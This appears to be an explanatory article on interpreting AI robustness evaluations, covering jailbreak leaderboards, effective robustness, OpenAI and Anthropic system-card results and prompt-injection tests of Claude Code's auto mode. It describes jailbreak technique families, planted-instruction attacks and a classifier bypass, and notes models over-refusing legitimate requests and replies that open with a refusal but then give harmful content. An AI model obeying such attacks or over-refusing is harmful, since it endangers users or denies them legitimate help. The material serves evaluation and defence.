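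Fixed tests are useful for finding regressions, which are failures that an update introduces, because every version of a model gets the same prompts. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 fixed prompts to an old and a new version, and each resists 950. The scores are identical, but the new version might fail on 30 prompts that the old one resisted, and resist 30 that the old one failed. The developer can then examine those 30 new failures. If the model's replies vary, the developer needs to try each prompt several times, but can still compare the versions prompt by prompt. A dynamic test would give the two versions different prompts, so the developer could not match the results this way.

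A shared fixed test also lets outsiders compare companies. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, companies have usually compared a new model with its own predecessor, which can show improvement but not whether the model meets a common standard.

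### FAR.AI's minimum bar

FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards and an accompanying leaderboard in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the test behind both in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The other 44 are 21 additions (such as giving the model a persona), 17 ways of transforming the text, and 6 scripted follow-up messages.

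Switching each of the 21 additions on or off already gives 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. Counting all the techniques and excluding invalid combinations, Timm and colleagues found more than 100 million possible attacks. They tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker, all of them static.

The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per area. Attacks that worked on at least half moved on to 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half moved on to the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that area.

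| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The first two costs are the total spending on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The other two are lower bounds. If 1,000 random attacks produce no successes, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work. The team calculated what an attacker would have to spend on average if the success rate were at that upper limit.

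A second estimate applies one method to all four models. It assumes that the attacker stops after finding one universal jailbreak and checking that it works reliably. Random attacks produced no universal jailbreaks in biology. Across the other areas, the cost ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. The lower bound for the other two models is still more than 100 times Grok's lowest cost, but only 24 to 46 times Gemini's. Dollar figures also depend on what each company charges for its model, so a high price can make a model look a little more robust.

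This estimate also corrects for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. If ten equally effective jailbreaks have an overlap of r between every pair, they count as 10/(1 + 9r) distinct jailbreaks. That is 10 when r is 0, about 1.8 when r is 0.5, and 1 when r is 1.

The judge probably made the test harder to fail. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates held for every attack, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to reach the measured 75% threshold. In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would average 67%. That might help explain why random attacks found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four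 models. But the judge's miss rate must have been lower for some attacks, because ten expert-chosen attacks passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

None of those biological jailbreaks was universal on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one. Repeating a fixed test can reveal this kind of regression.

### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

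A failed test gives an example of a working attack. Failing FAR.AI's test also shows that the weakness was avoidable, since the techniques are widely available and other companies already use defences that stop them. Random judging errors are unlikely to produce a false failure, because an attack has to work on three quarters of 72 requests.

Passing the fixed test is weaker evidence than failing it. The 1,500 attacks are less than 0.002% of the possible combinations, and the test leaves out every attack that adapts to the model's replies. Claude Fable 5 had no universal jailbreaks, yet Franco's TAP search broke it on 5.0% of harmful requests. Both results can hold because a search can succeed on individual requests without finding a method that works on most of them.

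Passing a fixed test is useful evidence that a model is secure, but far from a guarantee. As an invented example, suppose that 5 of 100 models are secure, meaning that they would withstand a determined attacker, and that all 5 pass the test. Of the other 95, 57 fail and 38 pass. Every model that fails is insecure, but only 5 of the 43 that pass are secure. Passing raises the chance that a model is secure from 5% to about 12%.

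The random attacks were a good guide to where the weaker models were vulnerable. Across the five areas on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rates of random and expert-chosen attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert found many more successful attacks, but mostly in the same areas. The test doesn't show where the strongest models are vulnerable, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic attacks can be especially effective against such models, but left them for future work because of their cost.

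## How to read a published robustness gain

Companies usually announce a robustness gain as two scores on one test, one for an older model and one for a newer model. Six checks help a reader find out how much of the difference comes from better resistance to attack:

1. Find the reference model and the date of the attacks. If the test's builders developed the attacks against the older model, its score is low by construction. If the attacks were public before the newer model finished training, that model may have learned from them.
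2. Find the score without an attack. For a classifier, this is its ordinary accuracy. For a jailbreak test, it is the result on the same harmful requests with no disguise. For a defence, it is the result with the defence switched off.
3. Separate refusals from resistance. A model can raise its score by refusing more of everything, so look for its refusal rate on harmless requests and for the share of prompts that got no reply.
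4. Subtract the improvement that general capability predicts.
5. Check the attack budget. Both models should have faced the same attacker, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback.
6. Work out how large the error could be, counting independent cases rather than repeated attempts at one case.

The order matters because if the older model was the reference model, its score is weak evidence of how easy it was to attack, and no later correction will make the two models' scores comparable.

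### Subtracting what capability predicts

A high capabilities correlation warns that better models tend to score higher anyway, but it doesn't say by how many points. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to calculate this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted the accuracy of many image classifiers on a harder test against their accuracy on the ordinary one, and fitted a line through the models that had no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

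effective robustness = score on the harder test − score the line predicts

Taori and colleagues were mainly interested in unfamiliar photographs, not attacks, but the same subtraction works for an adversarial test. Suppose, for example, that the line fitted across models is

predicted score under attack = 12.5 + 0.65 × score without attack

and that a developer replaces an old model with a new one:

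| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without attack | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| Score under attack | 58% | 73% | +15 |
| Score the line predicts | 58% | 71% | +13 |
| Effective robustness | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The developer can truthfully announce a gain of 15 points. The line predicts a 13-point gain for any model that improved this much on the ordinary test, so capability doesn't explain the other 2 points.

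Those 2 points may be noise. If the test has 400 cases, a score of 73% has a 95% margin of about 4.4 points either way, and reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,900 cases. Models also scatter around the line. If a typical model lies 3 points above or below it, a model 2 points above is unremarkable.

The other 13 points still help anyone who relies on the model, since it fails less often under attack. The subtraction shows only whether the developer's robustness work achieved more than general progress would have.

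A developer can avoid the line by comparing a model with a retrained copy of itself. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini to put a system's instructions ahead of a user's. Its score on conflicts between the two rose from 84% to 95%, while its score on GPQA, the science test, stayed at 83%. Capability therefore explains little or none of the gain. OpenAI also reported that the share of chat comparisons the model won against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

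### When the line misleads

The line works best when the models used to fit it have had no robustness training. Taori and colleagues could find plenty of image classifiers like that, but nearly every chat model has had some safety training, and newer models have usually had more. A line fitted through chat models therefore rises partly because of safety training. Subtracting it removes some of the effect the reader wanted to measure, and a developer whose safety training is as good as everyone else's gets an effective robustness of about zero.

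On many jailbreak tests, resistance is only weakly related to capability, so subtracting the score predicted from capability is little different from subtracting the average score. The fourth check matters most for tests such as ANLI and ImageNet-A, where models score by getting a task right.

Straight lines also fit badly near the ends of the scale. On a test set filtered against a reference model, other models of that generation may all score close to zero, as DenseNet-121 did on ImageNet-A, and scores may then climb steeply for later models. A single line through both groups fits neither well. Converting percentages to logits helps when scores bunch near 0% or 100%, but it doesn't remove a bend caused by the filtering. The newest model is often more capable than any model used in the fit, so its predicted score is an extrapolation.

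A model can also rise above the line by training on items similar to those in the test. Su and colleagues' retrained Qwen3-8B did so on DistractionIF, and nearly all of its gain would count as effective robustness.

### The Resilience Gap

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a simpler subtraction that needs no other models. Its "Resilience Gap" is a system's safety score without jailbreaks minus its score with them. For text models, the first score comes from AILuminate, an existing safety benchmark. MLCommons then applies a standard set of attacks, including role-playing, misdirection and encoding. It uses the same automated evaluator for both scores, so the gap cannot come from a change of evaluator.

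The average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack in version 0.5 of the benchmark. The average for five models that also accept images fell by 25.27 points. 35 of the 39 text models also dropped on the benchmark's coarser scale of safety grades.

The gap and effective robustness can lead to different conclusions. In the worked example, the older model loses 12 points under attack (70% to 58%) and the newer one loses 17 (90% to 73%). Judged by the gap, robustness got worse, even though the newer model does better both with and without an attack. But the newer model starts from a higher score, and the line predicts that a model of its ability would lose 19 points, so a loss of 17 is slightly better than expected.

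A small gap is therefore a poor goal by itself. A system that falls from 50% to 45% has a much smaller gap than one that falls from 95% to 75%, but it is far less safe under attack. A system that refuses everything has no gap. MLCommons' two scores are more informative separately than as a difference. Because the attacks are a fixed set, the first check still applies to the score under attack.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 models

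OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has enough detail for a reader to try most of the checks. A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. This one covers GPT-6 Astra, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and compares them with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (The models have since had successors, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out in November.) These are some of the results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, given as the share of attacks that each model resisted:

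| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 85.8% | 73.8% | 97.3% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 79.8% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

The largest gains fail the first check because attacking programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI explains that low scores for those models are therefore expected, so the rise from 5.8% to 97.3% in biology doesn't measure how much robustness improved. In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI gives the cyber result as 91.5%, against 59% for the older model. Someone who read only that sentence would not know why the older model scored so low.

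OpenAI took more care over exposure. It kept one attacker out of the training data and used that attacker for half of the prompts, so Astra could not have done well on those by learning the attacker's habits. This does not address selection, because those prompts were also aimed at older models.

Comparisons among the three GPT-6 models avoid most of the selection problem. Luna resisted more cyber attacks than Sol, and their 95% intervals narrowly avoid overlapping (83.8% to 90.5% for Luna and 75.4% to 83.5% for Sol). The third check matters here because OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

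Capability explains little of GPT-6 Sol's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found the two comparable in cyber ability, and they scored 60.8 and 60.5 on its professional health benchmark. That leaves selection and robustness training as the likely causes, and a dynamic test helps distinguish them. OpenAI tested both models against attackers that were not used in training and that adjust to each model's answers over several messages. A model succeeded only if it withstood every attempt in the budget. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the October update to the card, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget. At least part of the improvement therefore seems real, though the fixed set can't show how much.

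GPT-6 Sol's highest scores are on the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a system's or developer's instructions outrank a user's. OpenAI tests this with direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the higher instructions, and indirect ones, which arrive through material the model reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of the direct attacks and 97.13% of the indirect ones.

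The direct score leaves almost no room to measure improvement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol already failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks. At the two models' reported rates, the old model would fail about five times in 10,000 attacks and the new one about once. Two equally robust models would differ by that much about one time in five. OpenAI calls this test saturated for GPT-6 Astra, which also scored 99.99%.

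The indirect score is lower and more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 2.87%, or by about a quarter. These rates are averages per query. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 24 tries would have about an even chance of getting through at the lower rate.

Both tests use attacks from GPT-Red, a program that OpenAI also uses for adversarial training. OpenAI found that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. But a model trained against GPT-Red may resist GPT-Red better than it resists other attackers.

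Astra's results show why it is useful to test with attacks from outside the company. On indirect attacks by GPT-Red, the company's own attacker, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about 3.5-fold per attempt if attempts are independent. The tests use different scenarios, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the two reductions aren't exactly comparable. Even so, the gain was several times larger against GPT-Red, as one would expect if some of the training was specific to it.

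### A newer Claude model that did worse

The checks also apply to an apparent loss, such as Fable 5.1's poor showing in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The table combines the results for TAP and PAP, the two attacks that all three models faced:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (four of five judges agree) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
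| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate if one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Success rate if all five must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

There is no reference model, because the attacks started afresh on each target. The third check matters more. An attempt that gets no reply cannot succeed, so

attack success rate = share of attempts with a reply × success rate among replies

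The published rates imply that, under TAP, Fable 5 replied to about 52% of attempts and Fable 5.1 to about 72%. TAP broke Fable 5 on 5.0% of attempts and Fable 5.1 on 8.8%. If Fable 5 had replied as often as Fable 5.1, and TAP had succeeded on the same share of those replies, it would have broken Fable 5 on 7.1% of attempts. More than half of the apparent decline in robustness under TAP therefore comes from Fable 5.1 replying more often.

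Replying more often explains almost none of the decline under PAP, the single persuasive rewording.

A missing reply still protects against the attacker, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But the same caution might frustrate people with legitimate questions, and the study can't show how often that happens because all 7,826 of its requests were harmful. A refusal at the start of a reply also doesn't guarantee that the rest is safe. Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's unanimously confirmed failures and found that about a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language. Most of those still went on to provide the harmful content.

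The main weakness in the comparison, covered by the fifth check, is that a newer program attacked Fable 5.1. Sampling error is small by comparison, at about 0.6 points either way on the TAP rate, but a large sample can't correct for a change of attacker. The new attacker probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the models, though. Under TAP, the failure rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% for Fable 5 to 5.49% for Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker would not lower that rate.

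The number of judges who must agree also affects the ranking. Fable 5 is the most robust model at every threshold, but the least robust is Opus 4.8 if one or two votes are enough and Fable 5.1 if three or more are required. The panel saw only the replies that an automated scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but could not recover successful attacks that the scorer had missed. The true attack success rates may therefore be higher.

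### No successes in 720 attempts

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, the agent sends each action to a classifier that blocks risky ones, instead of asking the user to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers planted harmful instructions in material the agent would read, and ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

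Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the reported results. Anthropic did not see the scenarios in advance, which reduces the risk of exposure. But every attack in the test was transferred, and nobody searched for one that would get past auto mode.

The zero is less impressive as evidence for auto mode because the models resisted nearly every attack without it, leaving almost no failures for it to prevent. When the latest Claude models ran with no permission checks, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

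OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the same scenarios. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran with full access, and 5.83% of the time when it ran with a comparable automatic reviewer. The attacks had been tuned on a Claude model, so they probably did not succeed more often because they suited OpenAI's model better. Anthropic acknowledges that a newer version of OpenAI's reviewer, released shortly before Anthropic published, could change the results.

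Zero successes do not mean zero risk. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. For 720 independent attempts, the upper bound is 0.42%.

Ten runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent, however. If an attack fails once because the model recognises it, the model will probably recognise it again. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the evaluation would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 4.1%. A correlation r between runs of the same scenario gives an effective number of attempts of roughly 720/(1 + 9r):

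| Correlation between runs | Effective number of attempts | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

r can't be estimated when every observed outcome is a failure, so a careful reader would use a figure nearer 4% than 0.4%. Adding scenarios would lower the bound more reliably than repeating the same ones.

Other results in Anthropic's announcement show that the classifier misses some dangerous actions. When 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one dangerous command, they stopped 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of that test used attacks that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement probably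 extends beyond the attacks it did see. These rates measure whether the classifier recognises a dangerous action, whereas in the 720 attempts the model could also ignore the planted instruction first.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. The upper bound applies only to attacks like the 72 in the test, whatever the value of r. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a later attack aimed at auto mode itself succeeded in most of a small number of runs.
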